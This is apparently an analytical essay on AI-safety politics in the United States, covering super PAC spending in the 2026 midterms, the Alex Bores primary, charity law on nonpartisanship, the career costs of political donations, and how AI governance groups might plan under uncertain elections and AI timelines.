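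The network also joined the South Carolina Senate race late, to support the Republican Darline Graham. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put its spending through two groups at $4.8 million. One of those groups reported spending $2.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

| Spending | Press total | Total from filings |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future on Flynn's race | $11.4 million (Willamette Week) | $11.4 million (ProPublica) |
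| Leading the Future against Bores | $8 million (NDTV Profit) | Just over $8 million (Scripps News) |
| Leading the Future, all races | At least $54 million (NDTV Profit) | $37.3 million (Citation Needed) |
| Leading the Future for Graham | $4.8 million (Miller and colleagues) | $2.5 million, one group only (Transformer) |

Public First's total is less certain. The group says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, but Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that filings showed nearly $28 million from all the safety-minded super PACs by late June. Public First kept spending after June, but some of the gap may also be money that it didn't have to report as independent expenditures.

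### The Alex Bores primary

Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. In October 2025 he announced a run for a safe Democratic House seat in Manhattan, and the next month Leading the Future named him its top target. Think Big's ads attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work for them.

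Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, according to NDTV Profit. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts the figure at roughly $13 million. City & State (2026) gives about $18 million because it also counts a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. By any of these counts, the AI groups supporting Bores outspent the one attacking him.

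He still lost to Micah Lasher, who led by 39 per cent to 35 with most of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had the support of Nadler, the retiring congressman, and $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, so the AI money was only one factor in the race.

The attack ads may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Eric Neyman, who studies political donations for AI safety, raised his estimate of Bores's chances from 20 to 30 per cent between October and April, partly because the attacks brought good publicity. Both men wanted Bores to win, but their account fits the result, since he started as an underdog and finished four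 points behind.

Lasher, the winner, agreed with Bores on much of AI policy. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. The AI groups therefore spent more than $20 million on a choice between two supporters of AI regulation. On election night, Lasher said he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" on children, jobs or the environment.

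Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about frightening other politicians. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), Neyman reported hearing from AI policy contacts in Washington that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions in case the group attacked them. If advisers were saying this in April, their advice became harder to defend after the midterms. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending.

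The victory also cost Leading the Future money. After the primary, Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation amid protests from OpenAI employees. In October, Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the group had named, said he wouldn't give again.

### Why win rates don't measure effect

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won their elections. Leading the Future backed 48, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races undecided. These are win rates of 59 and 85 per cent, but they don't show which group changed more results. What matters is:

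seats gained by spending = seats won − seats the same candidates would have won without it

Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 per cent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 30 per cent chance. It should expect about 41 wins even if its ads have no effect. A group that backs 17 candidates with an average chance of 45 per cent should expect between 7 and 8 wins. If it wins 10, its support might have gained two or three seats, or it might have been lucky. These chances are invented, but they show how the group with the lower win rate could have had more effect.

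Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually back incumbents, who nearly always win. That money might still buy a group access, because a member in a safe seat may take its calls, but a win rate doesn't measure access.

A strong national swing to the Democrats makes the 2026 results even harder to interpret. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won a competitive House seat there with help from Public First. He may well have won without it, since Democrats also won a Senate seat that year in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. The defeat of Graham, the Republican in that race, doesn't prove that Leading the Future's ads were useless, because they may have reduced the margin.

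Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, also won with Public First's support. His San Francisco district is safely Democratic, so the money could only have mattered against other Democrats. Wiener was already a well-known state senator, so again it is hard to say how much the money helped.

Valerie Foushee of North Carolina may be a better example of effective spending. She narrowly won her Democratic primary in March after a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million on her behalf, and she co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. If the ads moved a few per cent of the vote, they probably saved her seat, but nobody has shown that they did.

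Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee their vote in Congress. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, has called for "federal guardrails" to ensure that AI development is careful and transparent.

### What campaign spending can change

Candidates who spend more tend to win more, but this is weak evidence that spending helps them win, because donors prefer candidates who already look likely to win. Randomised experiments avoid this problem.

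In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 such experiments with nine of their own. They found that, on average, visits, calls, mail and ads had no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. There were rare exceptions. Contact long before election day could persuade people, but the effect faded. Campaigns could also persuade people when they worked unusually hard to find voters who would care about a candidate's unusually unpopular positions.

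This finding is about changing people's minds. There is better evidence that efforts to get more supporters to vote work. Focus for Democracy's estimate of about $142 per extra vote came from registering people by mail.

Campaign money is more likely to change the result of a primary than of a general election. In a general election, most voters already know which party they prefer, and ads rarely change that. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party and many are unknown, so an ad may be the first thing a voter learns about them. Turnout is also low. Recent primaries in Bores's district attracted about 90,000 voters, so one percentage point was about 900 votes.

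It's hard to say what one of those votes costs. Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, found one study of congressional elections in the 1990s that estimated $145. He also found an experiment in which mailings seemed to gain one vote for every 12 households, but he doubted the result because it would make votes so cheap. Flynn's $1,200 per vote is an average, so it doesn't show what the last dollar bought. Some Oregon voters saw three ads in one television programme, and a fourth can't have helped much.

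The same thing probably happened in Manhattan. If 90,000 people voted, Lasher's four-point lead was about 3,600 votes. At the $300 per vote that Neyman assumed at the start of the race, closing the gap would have cost $1.1 million. Public First spent more than ten times that and Bores still lost, so by the end an extra vote must have cost far more than $300, or spending couldn't win him the votes he needed.

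### What was a donation to Bores worth?

Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, published an unusually detailed estimate on the day Bores entered the race. It went like this:

1. Bores had a 1.6 per cent chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. An extra vote cost $300, so 1,000 votes cost $300,000. One extra percentage point in his chance of winning therefore cost about $190,000.
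3. Money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because a strong start attracts endorsements. That reduced the price to about $75,000.
4. Generous donations might provoke more spending by his opponents, which raised the price by about a tenth, to $85,000.

Neyman then estimated how much Bores would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe if he won. He thought wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would reduce it by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounts for a tenth of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2 per cent better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might later become a senator or cabinet secretary:

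0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

The 2 per cent is the most doubtful number. One member is about 0.2 per cent of Congress, so Neyman was assuming that Bores would have about ten times an average member's influence on AI. That's possible for someone with a computer science degree who makes AI his main subject, but new members of Congress rarely have that much influence on anything.

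Dickens checked the first half of the estimate and found it reasonable. His own middle range for the price of a percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000. Most of that uncertainty came from the cost of a vote. He also thought Neyman had allowed too little for opponents' spending.

The price had also risen by April. Neyman then thought a $3,500 donation would win about five votes and raise Bores's chances by a little over 0.01 percentage points, which works out to roughly $350,000 per point. He still considered donating to Bores the best available way to make AI go well.

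A simpler estimate shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a hundred people had each given $3,500 in April, raising Bores's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. Suppose also that electing him instead of Lasher would raise the chance of a good AI law by 2 points, and that the law would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 points. The last two numbers are invented. The benefit is:

0.01 × 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.0000004, or 0.4 in a million

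In the earlier example, a $10 million grant for testing AI models cut the chance of catastrophe by 30 in a million. At that rate, $350,000 would cut it by about 1 in a million, so the testing grant does better than the April donations. The comparison might have been different if donors had given earlier or Bores had faced another opponent.

| When the hundred people give | Main rival | Increase in chance of a good law if Bores wins | Benefit |
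|---|---|---|---|
| April | Supports AI rules | 2 points | 0.4 in a million |
| April | Opposes AI rules | 5 points | 1 in a million |
| Launch day | Supports AI rules | 2 points | 1.6 in a million |
| Launch day | Opposes AI rules | 5 points | 4.1 in a million |

The best case is ten times better than the worst, even with the same candidate and the same law. Neyman's figures for launch day would give about 8 in a million. His October post named Lasher as the favourite but didn't compare the two candidates' records on AI, even though donors were trying to influence the choice between them.

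A race can also be uncertain without being close, since either candidate might win by a lot. In 2022 a betting site gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50 per cent chance each, which meant only that traders didn't know who would win. Some effective altruists concluded from the odds that a few votes could decide the result, but Salinas won by 19 points.

### Ozy Brennan's case for donating

At the end of 2025, Ozy Brennan, a writer well known among effective altruists, made a broader argument in *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates*. Brennan urged Americans who care about AI safety to give to Bores and Wiener, and other readers to give to moderate Democrats in winnable seats. Brennan thinks Trump is concentrating power in the presidency and that his cuts to foreign aid will kill millions of people. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, Trump's administration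 will also write the rules for it.

Brennan's best argument for small donors is that billionaires can't replace them. Moskovitz provides most of the money in effective altruism, but he can't give a candidate more than any other citizen can. Direct donations also go further than super PAC money, because candidates pay less for advertising and can plan all their spending together, while a super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs.

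This argument applies to a few thousand dollars per donor, so it does little to justify the tens of millions spent by Public First. It also doesn't show that donating to candidates beats the alternatives. One reader asked for a comparison with AI safety groups or malaria nets, but the post doesn't include one. Neyman, however, guessed that $500,000 to $1 million could start one extra person on a career in AI governance, and that ten such careers would probably do less good than having Bores in Congress.

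Another reader rejected Brennan's view of Trump, arguing that officials should answer to a president whom voters can remove, so bringing independent agencies under his control makes the government more democratic. The reader conceded that withholding money Congress had approved was "not great" but thought Democrats had broken similar rules first. Someone who agrees has little reason to fund Brennan's moderate Democrats but could still support Wiener, because the case for him rests on his AI laws.

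Both of Brennan's AI candidates were Democrats, so donations to them are more likely to increase partisanship. Donors can partly offset this by supporting Republicans who take AI risks seriously, as Public First did with Celeste Maloy of Utah. Donors should also consider how a public record of their political donations could affect a later job in government.

### Does backing a loser antagonise the winner?

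Most underdogs lose, and the winner may remember who opposed them. In the April example, Bores had a 70 per cent chance of losing. If the hundred donations made the winner even 0.03 percentage points less likely to bring about a good AI law, the expected harm would be:

0.7 × 0.0003 × 0.002 = 0.4 in a million

That cancels the whole benefit. A politician probably won't resent a hundred people who each gave $3,500 to a rival, but a super PAC that spends millions is much easier to remember, especially if it runs attack ads.

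Protect Our Future did this to Salinas in the last days of her primary. *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6* (2022), another post on the EA Forum, complained that her supporters had to spend heavily to answer the ads, some of which it called untrue. She then won a close general election against a wealthy Republican, so donors who cared about pandemics had spent money opposing someone who went on to represent the district in Congress.

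Lasher is a milder case. Public First mostly promoted Bores, and after the primary Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules. He has his own record on AI regulation, and his voters dislike AI companies, so he has good reasons to keep that promise even if he resents the spending. The greater risk may be that he now thinks of AI safety advocates as one of two industry factions.

Donors can reduce the danger by funding only positive ads and by staying out of races where both leading candidates would support good AI laws. They could also put more money into state elections, which usually cost much less than races for Congress. Bores, Wiener and Rutinel all worked on AI laws as state legislators. The industry is funding state races too. The Los Angeles Times reported in February that Meta had set aside $65 million for them.

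## What does staying nonpartisan protect, and what does it cost?

Staying nonpartisan protects a US charity's tax exemption and keeps more government jobs open to its staff. It offers less protection from political attack, because officials have also targeted people and companies in AI over past employers and policy disagreements. The biggest drawbacks come from avoiding the subject of politics altogether, which neither the law nor nonpartisanship requires.

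### What US law allows

Most US charities and think tanks are 501(c)(3) organisations, named after a section of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the organisation may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. The ban covers campaign donations and any statement made on the charity's behalf. A charity that breaks it can lose its exemption or owe a special tax, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. (The IRS is the US tax authority.)

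A charity can still hold public forums, publish voter guides and register voters, provided it doesn't favour a candidate. It can also criticise a president's AI policy. Its staff can support candidates in their own time if they don't use the charity's name or money.

A charity can also lobby for or against laws, as long as lobbying isn't a "substantial part" of what it does. The IRS judges this case by case, looking at time as well as money. Charities that want a clearer rule can choose a spending limit instead, which the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out. A charity that spends $1 million a year on its mission may spend this much of it on lobbying:

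(20% × $500,000) + (15% × $500,000) = $175,000

The lobbying limit never exceeds $1 million, however large the charity. Many charities don't lobby at all, according to The Conversation's *Charities are allowed to do some lobbying*.

A 501(c)(4) advocacy group has more freedom. Lobbying can be its main activity, and it can do some campaign work if that isn't its main activity, though the IRS may tax the campaign spending. An archived IRS chart, *Common Tax Law Restrictions on Activities of Exempt Organizations*, compares these groups with political organisations, the category that includes super PACs:

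| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | Political organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors can deduct gifts | Yes | No | No |
| Can lobby on laws | Within limits | Yes | Within limits |
| Can support candidates | No | Within limits | Yes |

Many causes therefore use both a charity and a sister group. The charity does research and public education with tax-deductible donations, while the sister group lobbies and endorses candidates with non-deductible donations. The two can share staff and an office, but they have to keep separate accounts because the charity can't pay for the sister group's campaign work.

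The IRS doesn't often enforce the campaign ban. It investigated 205 charities for political campaigning between 2010 and 2017, about 26 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026).

The government has also tried to loosen the ban for churches. Two churches and two religious nonprofits sued over the ban in 2024, and the Trump administration later joined them in asking a judge to stop the IRS from enforcing it against the churches. The judge dismissed the case in March 2026. In September the Justice Department told an appeals court that it largely agreed with the religious groups, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026).

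None of this lets an AI policy institute endorse anyone. The Treasury's planned guidance covers houses of worship, and the ban applied in full to the 2026 midterms (National Law Review, *Religious Organizations and Political Activity*, 2026). Some of the churches' supporters argued that the rule is vague enough for the IRS to enforce it selectively. AI charities should worry about that too, because an administration that dislikes them could investigate their voter guides while overlooking a friendly church's endorsement.

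### Donors and government jobs

Nonpartisanship helps a charity raise money. *Politics is an EA blindspot*, an EA Forum post mostly about the drawbacks of neutrality, says that most donors in effective altruism strongly prefer or are legally required to fund nonpartisan charities. Some think tanks may also refuse money from people who have given to Democrats, so donors' political contributions can limit which groups they can fund later.

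The more common worry is about government careers, because donations to federal candidates are public and administrations care about loyalty. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a guide for technical people who care about AI safety, advises anyone who is seriously considering a policy career and is willing to work for Republicans to make no political donations. Its author isn't a policy expert but consulted about seven people who know the field. The guide makes an exception for people who would otherwise give at least $10,000 over two years and don't want a political appointment under a Democrat. It advises them to give only to Republicans.

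For everyone else there is a quiz. People who score 11 or more are unusually good candidates for a job in a Republican administration, so they shouldn't donate to Democrats. A donation to Kamala Harris in 2024 loses points under several headings at once:

| Reason for losing points | $3 donation | $1,000 donation |
|---|---|---|
| Ever gave to Democrats | 1 | 1 |
| Gave to Harris, Biden or Clinton | 2 | 2 |
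| Gave to Democrats in the last four years | 1 | 1 |
| Gave Democrats at least $1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Total lost | 4 | 5 |

A $3 donation does almost as much damage to the donor's job prospects as a $1,000 one and hardly helps the candidate. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* reports that several people in AI governance said donations of under $10 do rule people out of jobs. In the quiz, people lose one point for being publicly linked to effective altruism and another for having worked for a strongly effective altruist organisation.

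These weights are guesses, and reviewers disagreed about whether the bar for the same item was too high or too low. The rules also differ between jobs. Officials can openly consider the politics of political appointees, because appointees serve at the president's pleasure. Most technical jobs are in the civil service. A commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* pointed out that donations aren't supposed to count there, although anyone can look them up.

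The guide's author doesn't want everyone to stop donating, and expects the government to need only about one to five very senior technical people from AI safety for especially important jobs. If hundreds of researchers stopped donating to stay eligible for those jobs, politicians who support AI safety would have less help against hostile super PACs.

A clean donation record doesn't guarantee a government post either. In 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, the government's AI testing office. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had only just realised he had worked at Anthropic. The department said only that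 it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

Staying neutral can also keep people out of government jobs. *Politics is an EA blindspot* points out that campaign work is a common way into an administration. The donations guide gives the example of Dean Ball, who worked at conservative and free-market institutions before he joined Trump's White House. That career didn't preserve his chances of working under a Democratic president.

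Suppose a committed partisan has a 10 per cent chance of getting an important job if their party wins and no chance if it loses, while a neutral expert has a 3 per cent chance either way. If each party wins half the time, the partisan's chance is 5 per cent and the neutral expert's stays at 3 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why neutrality isn't always the best career choice. A field with committed people in both parties would have candidates whichever party won, and neutral experts could still fill the civil service jobs.

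### Does neutrality prevent retaliation?

Staying out of elections removes one reason for officials to attack an organisation, but they may have others. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about two contract limits on military use of Claude, but Hegseth still used it to attack effective altruism.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, later said that Claude had a "different policy preference" built into it, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He denied that the government meant to punish Anthropic, though a federal judge later found that it did mean to. A nonpartisan AI safety group also has policy preferences, and it can't drop them without giving up its purpose.

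Employees' political histories can still make a company easier to attack. Around the time of the dispute, Anthropic promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked on Barack Obama's National Security Council, to head of public policy. Conservatives objected, and Fox News' *Anthropic's political footprint emerges after Trump blacklisting* cited an article she had shared in 2020, in which a Republican governor explained why he had turned down Trump's help with COVID tests. Her record hadn't caused the dispute, but critics used it against the company.

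Access also came back fairly quickly. By June the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously and helped reopen contact with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic had something Bessent needed, but a small policy institute has less to offer, so it depends more on officials trusting its motives and has more to lose by taking sides.

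### What silence costs

*Politics is an EA blindspot* argues that effective altruists pay more for neutrality than they realise. The US government may be the most important actor for almost every problem they work on, yet they rarely discuss its politics in public. The post describes several results:

- People assume politics can't matter much, because senior figures never mention it.
- Writers who value honesty hide what they think.
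- Research that has to discuss parties or politicians gets very little funding.
- Groups that do analyse politics keep the results to themselves, so nobody can build on them.
- Some people go on planning as if Trump's government were Biden's "with some Republican flavoring".

The last problem matters most for AI governance. For example, someone who expected ordinary Republican deregulation would not have planned for the export controls on Anthropic.

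The post's only evidence is its author's impression that people are often surprised by basic facts about current politics. Effective altruists may also know more than they publish. A commenter on *Has EA given up on politics*, another Forum post, thought that effective altruists who work in politics keep quiet about the connection. If so, some of the knowledge exists, but newcomers and small organisations can't use it.

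One reader complained that the post never shows that politics is neglected or tractable. Another replied that it doesn't need to, because its point is that people should understand the political context of their existing work, not that they should take up politics as a new cause. That reply is right about most of the post. An AI policy group that spends a few days working out who will chair a Senate committee is doing its ordinary job. But the objection does apply to the post's other suggestion that some people should go into campaigns, since they would have to give up other work.

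### Could foresight have saved foreign aid?

The post's main example is the destruction of US foreign aid in 2025 by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk. The post calls this probably the biggest event in global health this decade and says it surprised most people.

One Forum user said afterwards that in about September 2024, after an hour or two of research, they had predicted significant cuts to foreign aid. They estimated that electing Harris would mean about $16 billion more in aid over four years, assuming that she would keep aid at Biden's level and that Trump would return it to the level of his first term.

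The user got the direction right but admitted they didn't foresee DOGE. Returning to Trump's earlier spending would have cut about $4 billion a year. Instead, the government closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and cut the vast majority of its funding, according to *American effective altruists should consider political...*, an EA Forum post.

The user thought that helping Harris would have been the most direct response. On the $16 billion estimate, a $10 million donation would have had to raise her chance of winning by about 0.06 percentage points to bring in as much aid as it cost:

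$10 million ÷ $16 billion = 0.0006

The threshold would have been lower still for anyone who had foreseen the size of the cuts. But nobody knows whether $10 million could have had even that much effect. One commenter doubted that all of effective altruism's resources could have stopped Trump, and thought the attempt would have antagonised him.

Lobbying Congress might not have worked either. The Forum post on political donations attributes the cuts to Musk's personal views, because both parties had supported USAID for sixty years. If that's right, a few more friendly members of Congress would have made little difference, while someone Musk trusted might have had much more influence. Few people would have known in September 2024 that his views would matter so much, but once he was choosing what to cut, it was worth trying to reach him.

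Contingency plans look like the best use of the forecast. Aid groups could have listed the programmes they most wanted to rescue, such as HIV treatment, and asked donors in advance for emergency money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan cost $500,000 and would save $20 million worth of programmes if the cuts came. It would be worth making if the chance of cuts were above 2.5 per cent. A charity could have done this legally and without saying who should win the election. The foreign aid cuts therefore support political forecasting much more than they support taking sides.

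### The dispute over conference events

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference series. In October 2025, *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* announced a talk on preserving US democracy at the New York conference, with a social event in Central Park afterwards.

A few months later, a commenter on the EA Forum said that CEA had banned all talks and events on democracy at its 2026 conference in San Francisco. According to the commenter, CEA cited its 501(c)(3) status, but was really afraid of angering the administration. The commenter and some colleagues organised an unofficial event nearby with two weeks' notice, and said it was well attended.

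This is one side's account of CEA's motives, and the same commenter reported a milder explanation. Someone at CEA who hadn't set the policy thought the organisers had been scrambling to decide what to do and had no real strategy.

The law doesn't require a ban like the one the commenter described. A charity can host a talk on courts or election security if it doesn't favour a candidate. But the IRS also looks at whether an event favours one in effect, and the San Francisco conference took place in a midterm year. A panel on which every speaker criticised the same party could have caused trouble, so a cautious lawyer might reasonably have asked for changes, though that is a much narrower step than banning the whole subject.

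It would also be understandable for organisers to avoid politics because they fear the administration, given what happened to Anthropic. But people who hear only the legal reason learn something false about the law, and may cancel their own legal events. *Politics is an EA blindspot* suggests that organisers should at least make clear that people avoid politics at their events because of restrictions, not because it is unimportant. This would take very little effort, although an organiser trying to avoid attention may not want to announce that they are afraid.

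### Would outsiders see the separation?

The usual compromise is a division of labour. *Politics is an EA blindspot* accepts that most of the community should stay nonpartisan, but recommends that some people write openly about politicians, some join campaigns in both parties, and a few funders pay for political research. The commenter who objected to the San Francisco policy similarly proposed that CEA stay cautious while a parallel set of organisations takes the political risks.

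Hostile critics probably won't respect the separation. *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* treats the movement's donors, think tanks and congressional fellows as a single network, and mentions that Dustin Moskovitz was one of Biden's biggest donors. James Erwin, who wrote it, works for Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes. Even on the EA Forum, a commenter on *Has EA given up on politics* said people could see Moskovitz's donations as effective altruism's tacit support for Democrats.

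But most of Erwin's article is about policy. He thinks AI regulation would cost American jobs and help China, so he would oppose AI safety groups even if Moskovitz had never given to a Democrat. The separation matters more for people who haven't made up their minds, such as a Republican committee aide who wants help with a bill on chip exports. The aide may accept that an institute is independent of a political group if the two have different staff, leaders and main funders. Separate legal forms alone won't convince many people, especially if a reporter discovers that one donor pays for both.

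Much of the work on political risk doesn't need a separate organisation. An AI charity can forecast elections, study how each party would govern AI and publish what it finds, provided it treats candidates fairly. Only endorsements and other campaign work have to happen elsewhere. Those who campaign should speak for themselves and never for "AI safety" or "effective altruism".

The compromise also needs Republicans, because the post calls for open partisans on both sides, as successful lobbies have. But its author, who admits that the community leans one way, doesn't know what to do about it. One reader suggested that if 80 per cent of members supported one party, the other 20 per cent should post about politics four times as often. Nobody could enforce that, and it would only balance what people say on a forum. If nearly everyone who takes political risks works for Democrats, a Republican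 senator will have good reason to doubt that the rest of the field is neutral.

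## Which plans make sense when the next government is uncertain?

When nobody knows who will govern next, an AI governance group should compare how its plans would do under each likely government, and avoid commitments that would be hard to abandon. It also has to consider when highly capable AI might arrive, because that affects whether the current president or a later one will make the most important decisions.

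### When should a forecast change the plan?

A forecast matters only if it changes which plan is best. Suppose a group can work on either a federal plan, such as a new testing programme, or a plan built on state laws and technical standards. The table shows how much good each plan would do, in invented units.

| | Favourable government | Hostile government |
|---|---|---|
| Federal plan | 10 | 1 |
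| States and standards | 5 | 4 |

If p is the chance of a favourable government, the plans are worth:

federal plan = 10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

states and standards = 5p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 + p

The federal plan is worth more when 8p is greater than 3, where p is the chance of a favourable government, so p must exceed 37.5 per cent. At 50 per cent, the federal plan is worth 5.5 and the other plan 4.5. If a new poll then raises the estimate to 70 per cent, the group should change nothing, because it already prefers the federal plan.

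Knowing the outcome in advance would let the group choose the federal plan under a favourable government and the other plan under a hostile one. At 50 per cent, that is worth:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

This is 1.5 more than the federal plan alone, so no forecast could add more than 1.5. Real forecasts add less. A forecaster who is right 80 per cent of the time adds 0.7. One who is right 60 per cent of the time adds nothing, because even after that forecaster predicts a hostile government, the chance of a favourable one is 40 per cent, and the group would keep the federal plan.

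It's easier to forecast who will win an election than how much a plan would achieve under each government. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

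Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead people about cause and effect. A serious AI accident might both help Democrats win in 2028 and make an AI law more likely. A forecaster could then correctly predict that a law is more likely if Democrats win, even though the accident would explain most of the difference.

### What does it cost to change plans?

Suppose a group loses 1 unit by changing plans. A group already running the federal plan should leave it only if the chance of a favourable government falls below 25 per cent, and a group already working with states should leave that plan only if the chance rises above 50 per cent. Between those figures, both should keep their current plans, so two groups can agree on the forecast and still sensibly run different plans.

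The calculation is different if a group can wait for the election result and switch afterwards. With a 50 per cent chance of a favourable government, the plans are worth:

| Cost of switching after the election | Start with the federal plan | Start with states and standards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

When switching costs less than 3, the group should start with the plan that suits the likelier government. The break-even point rises from 37.5 to 50 per cent, because a group that starts with the states can still get most of the benefit of a favourable government later. This assumes that the group loses little by running the wrong plan before the election.

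Moving between federal and state work is hard mostly because it depends on relationships and trust. A lobbyist who knows Senate staff may know nobody in Sacramento, and a state legislator may not return calls from a group that stopped working with them last year. Funders can make the move easier by letting groups change projects without applying for a new grant.

### Will highly capable AI arrive before January 2029?

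Trump's term ends in January 2029. Forecasts for the arrival of highly capable AI fall on both sides of that date, and in November 2026 those predicting the earliest arrival shifted to much earlier dates.

The main reason was a study of Anthropic by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying competitors could use it.

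Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

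The group's forecasts have moved a lot within a year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for a lesser milestone, AI that could replace a company's software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. At that point, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration the group now infers from METR's report.

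Other forecasters expect highly capable AI much later. The median expert estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That date isn't directly comparable with the 2027 forecast, because AI could take over AI research before most experts agreed that AGI existed.

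The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives evidence for caution about fast forecasts. AI does much worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than on benchmark tasks. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly than the fast forecasts implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because it hasn't released comparable detail. Those who expect fast progress and those who doubt it are therefore partly looking at different companies, and outsiders can't check the most important evidence for the fast view.

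Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have been somewhat more accurate so far. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on world events, had underestimated it most. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But 18 months of steady progress is a weak test of anyone's ability to predict when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that no group's forecasts are reliable enough to rule AGI before 2030 in or out.

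### Today's government or the next one?

Suppose one plan tries to influence the current government, perhaps by getting money for AI testing into a 2027 spending bill. It does 8 units of good if highly capable AI arrives before January 2029 and 2 if it arrives later. A second plan trains staff and prepares laws for the next president. It does 1 unit of good if the AI arrives before that date and 6 if it arrives later. These numbers and the probabilities in the table are invented.

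| Planner's view | Chance of arrival before January 2029 | Plan for today's government | Plan for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the fast forecasts | 70% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Unsure who is right | 40% | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Accepts the slow forecasts | 10% | 2.6 | 5.5 |

The plans break even at about 36 per cent, so someone who is unsure should find the choice close and would have good reason to support some of each.

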